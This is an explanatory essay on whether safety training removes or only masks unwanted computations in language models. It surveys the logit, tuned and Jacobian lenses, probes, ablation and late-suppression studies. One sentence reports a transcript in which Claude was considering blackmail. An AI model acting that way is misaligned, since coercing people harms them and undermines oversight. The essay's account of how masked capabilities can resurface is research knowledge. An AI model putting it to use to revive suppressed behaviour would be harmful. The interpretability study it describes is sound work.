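# Does safety training remove unwanted computations or mask them? Evidence from the layers of language models

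## How a language model forms an answer, and what safety training might change

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A selection rule picks one token, which is added to the passage, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, after which it can reproduce most of what people write, including insults, other people's private details and instructions for causing harm. They then give it safety training so that it stops producing answers of that kind. Judged by the model's outputs, this works reasonably well, since the model refuses or gives a milder answer.

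The later stage's effect on the computation behind the output is much less obvious. The model might still compute the old answer partway through and then favor another. It might no longer compute the old answer on ordinary prompts but keep the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that could produce it. Or training might have removed the answer. The difference matters to anyone who relies on such a model, because an answer that remains in the model can return after further training, after compression or under an unusual prompt, while a removed answer would have to be taught again.

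### From tokens to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that makes the question about safety training easier to state. The network turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps a running version of that vector at the token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. In GPT2-medium, a small, older model that researchers still study because its size is manageable, the vector has 1,024 entries and passes through 24 layers.

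Each layer has attention heads and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions. After "The capital of France is", the prediction forms at the last position, so something has to bring information about "France" over to "is". The MLP block works on one position at a time and turns what is already there into something further, such as the name of a city. Heads and MLP blocks alike take the current vector as input and add their result to it. No layer replaces the vector. After the last of $L$ layers, then,

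$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's original vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the additions from the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $\ell$.

To get a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for every token, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities: a token $w$ with score $s_w$ gets $e^{s_w}/\sum_v e^{s_v}$. (Real models also rescale the vector just before this step, which complicates the arithmetic but leaves the picture intact.)

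Because the residual stream is a sum, a token's final score is also a sum. Every attention head and MLP block contributes to it, and some contributions can be negative. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream until a later component removes it, and they saw hints of components that do this by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. So one layer can raise an answer's score and a later one can lower it again. Someone who looks only at the output would not see this. The unembedding normally runs only at the end, but researchers can also apply it to intermediate layers to see which token scores highest there. This technique is called the logit lens, and *PatchLens* (2026) explains it for non-specialists.

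### What the training methods optimize

Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts with approved responses, and raises the probability of each token in the response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people who compare pairs of responses. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with. In symbols, RLHF maximizes

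$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the predicted reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL term measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preferred and dispreferred responses.

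Unlearning is further training that targets particular knowledge, such as facts about a named person. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the common setup. The model is trained not to output the answers in a "forget set" when it gets the matching prompts, while a "retain set" protects everything else. Some methods instead target activations, the values inside the network while it processes a text. They push the residual stream at a chosen layer away from its usual value when the text concerns the unwanted subject.

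These preference methods all fail to distinguish deleting an answer from masking it, although the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives good advice for most purposes when it warns against treating them as one interchangeable pipeline. Suppose two settings of the weights give identical probabilities for every response to every training prompt, but the old answer is gone in one and canceled by a late layer in the other. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO score the two settings the same, and so does unlearning when its objective concerns outputs. An objective over activations constrains a chosen layer on a chosen collection of texts, but it doesn't determine what the rest of the weights could still do. None of these methods therefore requires deletion. Since training starts from a model that already has the answer, and RLHF penalizes every departure from that model's behavior, one might even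 expect a smaller change than deletion.

Training that does not require a capability to be deleted can still delete it, and only measurements inside the model can settle whether it did. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concludes from what RLHF optimizes that the capability to generate harmful content is still there and has only become less likely to show. That may well be true of many models, but it does not follow from the training objective.

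Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that encode a model's knowledge and skills, so it is also an overreach to picture a neutral model with a detachable safety filter on top. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) rejects that picture for this reason. But the old answer could still survive the training, because every weight can shift a little without losing what it contributed before.

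### Three states behind one safe output

As an invented example, suppose a prompt has only two candidate next tokens, an unwanted answer and a safe alternative, and the alternative has a score of 2 from the middle layers onward. Before safety training, the unwanted answer scores 5, which gives it a probability of 95%. After safety training, its final score is 1, which gives it a probability of 27%. There are at least three ways its score could change across the layers and still end at 1.

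| | Unwanted answer's score after the middle layers | Its final score | Weights that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5 | 5 | present and active |
| Late suppression | 5 | 1 | present and active |
| Bypass | 1 | 1 | present, no longer triggered |
| Erasure | 1 | 1 | gone |

In late suppression, the model favors the answer at intermediate layers, and later layers then lower its probability. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a simple example, in which the prompt tells a 28-layer model to avoid a certain word. The word's probability, as measured by the logit lens, stays near zero through layer 21. On prompts where the model obeys, the probability then rises, peaks around layer 25 and falls before the output, whereas on prompts where it disobeys, the probability keeps rising. Without the instruction, the probability rises almost identically for both groups of prompts.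 Because the suppression here comes from an instruction in the prompt, the example illustrates the pattern but isn't evidence that safety training works this way.

Bypass leaves the weights that would produce the answer in place, but the model's state no longer triggers them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found this in GPT2-medium after they trained it with DPO to prefer nontoxic text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, the average score from an automated toxicity rater fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Before this training, they had located vectors in the MLP blocks that promote toxic words whenever the residual stream activates them. DPO barely changed these vectors, but the same prompts now activated them less. The logit lens showed much less promotion of a toxic word in the layers before the output, so there was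 less to cancel.

Masking is a convenient name for late suppression and bypass together: the output changes while the means of producing the old answer remain.

Erasure is a far stronger claim. It means that no test can distinguish the model from one that never learned the answer. The proper standard is therefore a never-taught reference, which is a second model trained in the same way but without the material in question. *Compared to What?* (2026) built such references, along with models in which the facts were present or deliberately suppressed, and found that outward behavior was not a valid way to tell them apart.

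Clear examples of erasure come from networks much smaller than a language model. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a network that compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs all 16. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one axis of the hidden space. Deleting that axis removed B's contribution to the hidden numbers, and later computation could not recover it. AUROC, which measures how well an output separates inputs with B from inputs without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.853 to 0.499. But A shared the axis, and the error in reconstructing A more than doubled. This suggests one reason why a training process that must also preserve other abilities might not erase a feature completely.

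In the same network, deletion can also begin without a training objective that targets B. Samanta and colleagues first trained the network to keep B's output near zero while they held the hidden representation fixed. They then let the representation change and trained only the other 15 outputs, with no term for B's output. B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, because B had been interfering with the other reconstructions and shrinking it made them more accurate. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden numbers, then detected B hardly better than chance (0.508), but a more flexible classifier still scored 0.718. B was therefore very faint but not erased, and a researcher with only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. B was statistically independent of the other features in this experiment, which is seldom true of facts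 in a language model, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models follow the same dynamics.

Much of the literature contrasts only two outcomes and so doesn't separate late suppression from bypass. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), a study of image classifiers, contrasts deletion with suppression, which there includes any information that remains recoverable from intermediate layers. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) likewise contrasts suppression with erasure in refusals to culturally sensitive questions. Two categories may be enough for deciding whether a model is safe to retrain or pass on, but not for interpreting evidence from the layers. Under late suppression, the old answer should show up at intermediate layers on the same prompts where the output is safe. Under bypass, it mostly shouldn't, and on those prompts bypass can look just like erasure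 at every layer, as in the last two rows of the table, so failing to find the old answer with a logit lens doesn't show that it is gone.

Some findings also fit the scheme only partly. Yang and colleagues found that after unlearning, the neurons that supported the target knowledge largely kept their influence, while other neurons gained influence against that knowledge. This is cancellation rather than bypass, but their main comparison pools neurons from all layers, so it does not establish that the cancellation happens late.

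### A precedent from word embeddings

Researchers had already encountered the difference between hiding a bias and removing it in word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Word embeddings are fixed vectors, one per word, that a program learns from text so that words with similar uses lie close together. They also pick up stereotypes from the text. One popular set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They eliminated the bias by this measure by setting the projection to zero for every word that ought to be neutral.

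Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender bias remained in word vectors after debiasing. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male-biased and half female-biased, and had a clustering algorithm sort the debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". With a second debiasing method, which tried to confine gender to a single coordinate while the vectors were being learned, the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

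An embedding table has no layers, so this cannot be a case of late suppression or bypass, but the problem with the objective still applies. The projection on "he" minus "she" measured gender associations well, and the debiasing methods changed that projection while leaving most of the distances between words as they were. Gonen and Goldberg had no vectors learned from text without stereotypes to compare against, and some of the grouping would probably appear in those too, since nurses and caregivers have more in common than gender. Still, accuracy that close to the original is hard to explain if the methods removed the associations.

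Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that erased knowledge often returns partly because existing unlearning methods overlook the model's token embeddings, the vectors with which the residual stream begins. When they added an embedding-editing step to existing methods, erasure improved consistently in the two models they tested, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

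## Reading an answer out of the intermediate layers

Gonen and Goldberg had one vector per word to examine, but a language model produces a new vector after every layer. Researchers have several methods for turning these vectors back into words or labels. The methods often give different results on the same vector, so a finding about a hidden answer depends a good deal on which method they used.

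### The logit lens and early decoding

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$, at the position where the next token is due. The researcher applies the model's own final normalization to it, multiplies by the unembedding $W_U$ and takes the softmax:

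$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

This method gives a full set of probabilities over the vocabulary at every layer, and at the last layer these are exactly the model's output. The method needs no training and only a single run of the model.

In a 48-layer GPT-2 model, the predictions read from successive layers went from nonsense or vague guesses to something close to the final prediction, often by the middle of the network. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". But a token can also emerge only in late layers for reasons unrelated to suppression. When a text repeated the words "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers, even though the model just had to copy it.

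The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and undo the rotation before the end. This would lose no information but make every intermediate reading meaningless. GPT-2 probably doesn't do this because, as nostalgebraist argues, each layer only adds to the residual stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors many small changes over a few big ones.

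Setting the contribution of every later layer to zero gives the same formula, so the logit lens also shows what the model would output if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Researchers call this use early decoding or early exiting. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used it to measure accuracy layer by layer. They gave GPT-J classification tasks with worked examples in the prompt, all labeled wrongly. Over 14 datasets, the full model averaged 37.4% accuracy, but it reached 47.7% when they zeroed every layer after the 16th. With correct examples, the same change lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. An early-decoded prediction can therefore be more accurate than the full model's output.

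### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: an unwanted answer, a refusal and some other word. The residual stream has two coordinates, and the rows of the unembedding are (1,0) for the answer, (0,1) for the refusal and (0,0) for the other word. The answer's score is then the first coordinate, the refusal's score is the second, and the other word's score is always 0. The example leaves out normalization.

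Let $h = (3,0)$ at a middle layer. The logit lens gives the answer a probability of $e^3/(e^3+1+1) = 0.91$. The later layers can turn $h$ into a refusal in several ways.

| What the later layers add | Final vector | Answer | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3,0) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0,4) | (3,4) | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| (−1,4) | (2,4) | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| (−3,4) | (0,4) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

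When the later layers add (−1,4), the answer's probability falls from 0.91 to 0.12, though its score falls only from 3 to 2. Most of the drop comes from the refusal's rise, since probabilities have to sum to 1. Even if no layer subtracts anything from the answer's score, as in the (0,4) row, its probability falls to 0.27. A steep fall in a plot of lens probabilities is therefore poor evidence that some component lowers the answer's score. One also has to compare that score with the scores of unrelated tokens, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

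If the later layers add (−3,4), they cancel the answer and the final vector is (0,4). A model that never computed the answer can also end at (0,4) if its middle layer is at (0,0), where the lens gives each token a probability of 1/3, and its later layers add (0,4). No test of the final vector can tell these two models apart, whether it uses the output probabilities or a trained classifier. They can be told apart only at the earlier layers, where the lens gives the answer a probability of 0.91 in the first model and 0.33 in the second.

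### When the middle layers use other coordinates

The example assumes that the middle layers already write the answer along the direction the unembedding reads. Suppose instead that they write it to a third coordinate, which the unembedding does not use, and that a later layer copies it into the first. At the middle layer, the logit lens would then give every token a probability of one third, as it would if the model had not computed the answer.

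In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The logit lens also systematically favored some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its token probabilities in GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's actual output probabilities by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas those of a small and a large Pythia model differed from each other by 0.0068 bits.

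Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a correction for each layer before the final normalization:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the skipped layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues froze the model's weights, ran it on ordinary text and adjusted $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell^{\text{tuned}})$, which measures how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's final output. This removed most of the bias and improved predictions at every layer.

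The layer at which an answer first appears depends partly on the lens used to read it. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the raw unembedding and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear map. The learned map made one computation visible six layers earlier.

Two separately trained lenses might differ even if the models do not, which complicates comparing a model before and after safety training. Belrose and colleagues tested whether one lens could serve for both models. They trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for conversation, with Vicuna's own unembedding. The lens did as well as one trained on Vicuna on conversations about helpful and harmless behavior, and only slightly worse on general text. However, Vicuna is only one case, and conversational fine-tuning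 isn't the same as training a model to refuse. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also compares models through lenses, to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt sets off.

### A lens that predicts the refusal

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can hide an answer that later layers suppress. In the worked example, suppose somebody trained the lens only on prompts where the model ends at (0,4). Setting $A_\ell$ to zero and $b_\ell$ to (0,4) would match the final output perfectly at every layer. Applied to the middle-layer vector (3,0), this lens would give the refusal a probability of 0.96 and hide the suppressed answer, to which the logit lens gives a probability of 0.91.

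Normal training texts are far more varied, but a milder version of the problem still occurs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$ alone, which is the same for every input. When the model had to identify Mars and then give its color, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens showed "Mars" in some later layers before it showed "red". According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, this happens because a map fitted from middle layers to final ones picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including things the model has yet to compute.

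Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, applied the tuned lens to refusals, training one lens on open-ended questions about hazardous science and another on multiple-choice versions. On the open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal's opening token climbed gradually from about layer 11 in both models they studied. Part of that climb could reflect what the lens had learned about open-ended questions in general. But the same lens also showed a gap between questions the model usually refused and those it never refused. A constant $b_\ell$ can't produce such a gap, so the hidden states must already have differed. That difference may have reflected something that predicts refusal, such as how dangerous the topic is, before the model had settled on refusing.

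Gurnee and colleagues proposed a replacement, the Jacobian lens, which doesn't train on the output at all. They nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and measure how the final residual stream moves, at the same position and at later ones. Averaging the effect over positions and about a thousand texts gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p_\ell^{\text{Jacobian}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

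When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. All three lenses were tested on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on every set. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing on two sets.

The result may not carry over to small models. The forum post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found the logit lens better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers it tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The choice of target could matter, since even in Claude the Jacobian lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens through most of the network. Agreement with the output is the wrong standard for a suppressed answer anyway. It seems sensible to show the logit lens alongside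 any fitted lens, and to be suspicious of a refusal that appears early only in the tuned lens.

### Answers longer than one token

A lens ranks single tokens, but most answers that safety training targets are longer. In one transcript that Gurnee and colleagues examined, Claude was considering blackmail, and the Jacobian lens showed only the fragment "black". A refusal is also hard to identify from a single token, because its first token may be a word like "I", which starts many helpful answers too.

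*Silent Dissent* (2026) shows how careful scoring can reduce the problem. It tests whether language-model agents that give in to a majority still represent the premise they started from. It counts a hit if the first token of any content word in an entity's name ranks in the top 100 of the vocabulary. It then subtracts the hit rate for a control entity, so that common words don't count as evidence, and leaves out the last layer, which is the output.

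Another approach builds a direction for a whole word. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that a given word would naturally continue, averaged the hidden states just before that word, and contrasted this average with those for other words. They tested the resulting "template lens" on questions with a hidden intermediate concept of one to four tokens. It worked about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer concepts. But the researcher has to choose the words beforehand, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the model's final output instead of the intermediate concept.

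None of this extends easily to an answer of several paragraphs. A model normally works out much of a long answer as it writes, so if it refuses at the first token, most of the answer may never have formed. Finding no trace of the answer at that position would be only weak evidence that the model could no longer produce it.

### Linear probes and what they learn

Probes avoid the vocabulary altogether. The researcher collects hidden states from one layer, labels each with the property of interest (whether a statement is true, say) and trains a simple classifier on them:

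$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b).$$

If a classifier trained on a layer's activations can predict a property well on examples outside its training set, the property is decodable from that layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced this technique and found that the classes a network had to distinguish became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

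Unlike the unembedding, a probe is trained on labels that the researcher supplies, so it may learn the task from those labels instead of reading the answer off the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by training probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't have encoded random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The probe with a hidden layer could therefore have got nearly all of its accuracy on the real tags from memorizing, even though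 it scored about the same on them as the linear probe.

The difference between real and control accuracy, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), probably because the first layer made it easier to recognize the word. Anyone plotting probe accuracy by layer to find where a model stores an answer could be misled in the same way.

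Selectivity is only a rough correction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialized model, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible performer on such a control task is a pure memorizer, which can only guess on unfamiliar words. Memorized labels are therefore useless if the probe's test set contains only people, places or words that were absent from its training set. Testing on held-out entities is especially important in unlearning research, where a probe trained on the forgotten facts could learn them again from its labels. This method works for properties that many entities share, such as a person's profession, but not for a fact unique to one person.

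Recent studies choose controls that test for the shortcuts a probe seems likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts success on a task from hidden states taken at different points in a written chain of reasoning. A probe could do well there by recognizing the position alone. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether models have seen test questions in training, also requires a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts. The same comparison makes sense for refusals, because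 harmful and harmless requests use different words, and a probe that separates them may be detecting only that difference.

A failed probe is only weak evidence that the property is absent. It shows that a linear classifier could not decode the property at that layer and position, but the property may be there in another form. In the small network of Samanta and colleagues, for example, only a more flexible classifier detected the faint feature. (Accuracy reliably below chance is a different case, which a later section discusses.) Even a well-controlled success does not show that the model uses the information. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

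### Changing the hidden state

Researchers can test whether later layers use information in a hidden state by changing that state and measuring the effect on the output. Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, lens readings had shown a forbidden word's probability rising and then falling in the late layers when the model obeyed its instruction. The study then patched activations from a run without the instruction into the run with it. At layers 20 to 27, this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed. On prompts where it had disobeyed, the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which fits the finding that naming a forbidden word sometimes makes it more likely. Patching early layers had no effect. The late layers therefore carry the instruction's influence, which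 the lens readings alone could not establish.

Halawi and colleagues followed their early-decoding result with ablations of GPT-J's late layers, zeroing the attention heads and the MLP blocks separately to remove their contributions. After wrongly labeled examples, the full model's accuracy was 37.4%. It rose to 47.6% without the late attention heads, almost the same as without the late layers altogether, but only to 38.0% without the late MLP blocks. The harm came mostly from the heads, which carry information over from the wrongly labeled examples.

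Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement, since later layers may rely on a component's average output and behave strangely without it. Mean ablation uses that average instead, and resampling ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen text. An ablation also needs a control, because removing almost any part of a network does some damage. When Epifantsev and colleagues ablated ten attention heads that promote answer letters in multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's opening token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers changed little, so the effect, though small, was specific to those ten heads.

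Interventions can also test the lenses. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected their tuned lens, then removed each one from the model. In the layer they highlight, a direction's influence on the lens correlated at 0.89 with its influence on the model's output, so the tuned lens does rely on features the model uses, even if it shows their consequences at too early a layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on questions that needed several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other two lenses.

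A causal test can confirm that an answer visible in the middle layers affects the output, so it is well suited to detecting late suppression. It is much less useful for detecting bypass, because the model never forms the answer and there is nothing to ablate. To measure how often these methods can tell bypass from erasure, researchers need models whose contents they already know.

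## Late suppression that safety training did not cause

Late suppression also occurs in models that have had no safety training. A model trained only to predict text can favor one answer at its middle layers and output another, because of a misleading example in the prompt or a bias toward outputting "1". Finding late suppression in a safety-trained model therefore doesn't by itself show that safety training caused it.

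### Overthinking

Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J wrongly labeled examples and found that it was about ten percentage points more accurate without its late layers, an effect they call overthinking. They tested 11 models, including GPT-J. Eight had no training beyond pretraining, and the other three, which were instruction-tuned versions, showed the same pattern.

The wrong labels followed a consistent rule within each prompt. For example, every vegetable might be labelled "sport" and every sport "animal". As the number of examples grew, up to 40, GPT-J more often chose the label that the false rule predicted. Accuracy measured with the logit lens was about the same with right and wrong labels up to a "critical layer", then rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

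GPT-J shows the largest effect, though. Skipping the late layers raised accuracy on wrongly labeled prompts from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Accuracy generally diverges between correctly and wrongly labeled prompts, but the benefit of skipping the late layers can be very small.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head looks back for an earlier passage that resembles the current one and promotes whatever came next. A false induction head does this with wrong labels. If "garlic" and "kale" both carry the label "sport", it attends to those labels when the new item is "beet", and raises the score of "sport". To find such heads, the researchers gave each head $h$ a score,

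$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i)$ is the head's attention from the new item $x$ to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of possible labels. A high score means that the head attends mostly to the labels of examples from the new item's own class.

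They computed these scores on a toy dataset, took the top five heads in GPT-J (about 1% of the total) and set their outputs to zero. Averaged over the 14 real datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correctly and incorrectly labeled prompts and lowered accuracy only slightly on the correctly labeled ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. Because the heads were chosen on a toy dataset and still mattered on real ones, the result is unlikely to be an accident of selection. But most of the gap remained, and when only half of the labels were wrong, removing the same heads closed just 15.1% of it.

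It is less clear whether these heads suppress anything. On the toy task, they raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, while the difference for random heads was about zero. They could have done this by lowering the right label's score, or by leaving it unchanged and raising the wrong label's, as in the (0,4) row of the earlier worked example. The middle layers may also reach the right answer in a fairly shallow way, by associating a favorable review with the word "positive". When the researchers replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task, early decoding did no better than chance.

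*In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a sharper version in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Lens accuracy was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 whatever the example labels were, but with misleading labels it fell to 0% by layer 14. It also fell to 49% in the control condition, so about half of the drop was not due to the misleading labels. Patching five layers recovered 89.2% of the difference between the conditions, which confirmed that the difference was causal.

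### Letter counts, forbidden words and repeated names

Small language models are bad at counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the base models did little better. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. The probes were tested on words that weren't in their training set, and they could recover the count whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

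Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and that their last layers then suppress it. Some of their evidence is convincing. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the last layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%, and patching identified a head in that layer that worked against the correct count. But they applied the logit lens only to prompts the model got wrong, and measured suppression as the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct count. This gap has to end up positive on such prompts, and it grows whenever "1" gains probability, even if the correct count's own score never falls. Probe accuracy in the same model also stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Some of the information may never have reached that position, which could explain some of the errors without suppression. Base and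 instruction-tuned models had very similar profiles, so safety training can't have created the pattern, whether it comes from suppression, missing information or both.

Forbidden words are a cleaner example of a late override. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, with and without an instruction to avoid that word. Among prompts where the model was at least 80% likely to give the word without the instruction, adding it reduced the word's average probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it disobeyed. The obedient and disobedient cases separated only in layers 22 to 27. At layer 27, the MLP block added 9.7 to the word's final score when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it disobeyed, while the attention heads subtracted 1.2 and 0.8. So the last MLP block strongly promotes the forbidden word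 even when the model obeys, and most of the difference at that layer comes from weaker promotion rather than stronger subtraction. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that the attention modules responsible for a shortcut around negation are in the second half of all six models it tested.

Greater attention to the forbidden word did not explain the model's failures in the same experiment. The model attended more to that word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes. The study has no base model, so instruction tuning may well have taught this model to obey such requests, but the instruction in the prompt still triggers the suppression.

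Pretraining alone can also build a component that lowers the score of an answer promoted elsewhere in the network. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through pretraining and tested them on unfinished sentences that mention one name once and another twice. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models tended to predict the repeated name instead. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter model was right only 31.7% of the time, although it was still getting better at predicting text in general. Several attention heads were already copying the repeated name to the output by then, but the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive. That head gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention, compared with 85% a thousand training steps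 later and 93% by the end of training. Its direct contribution to the repeated name's score fell from −0.03 to −6.22.

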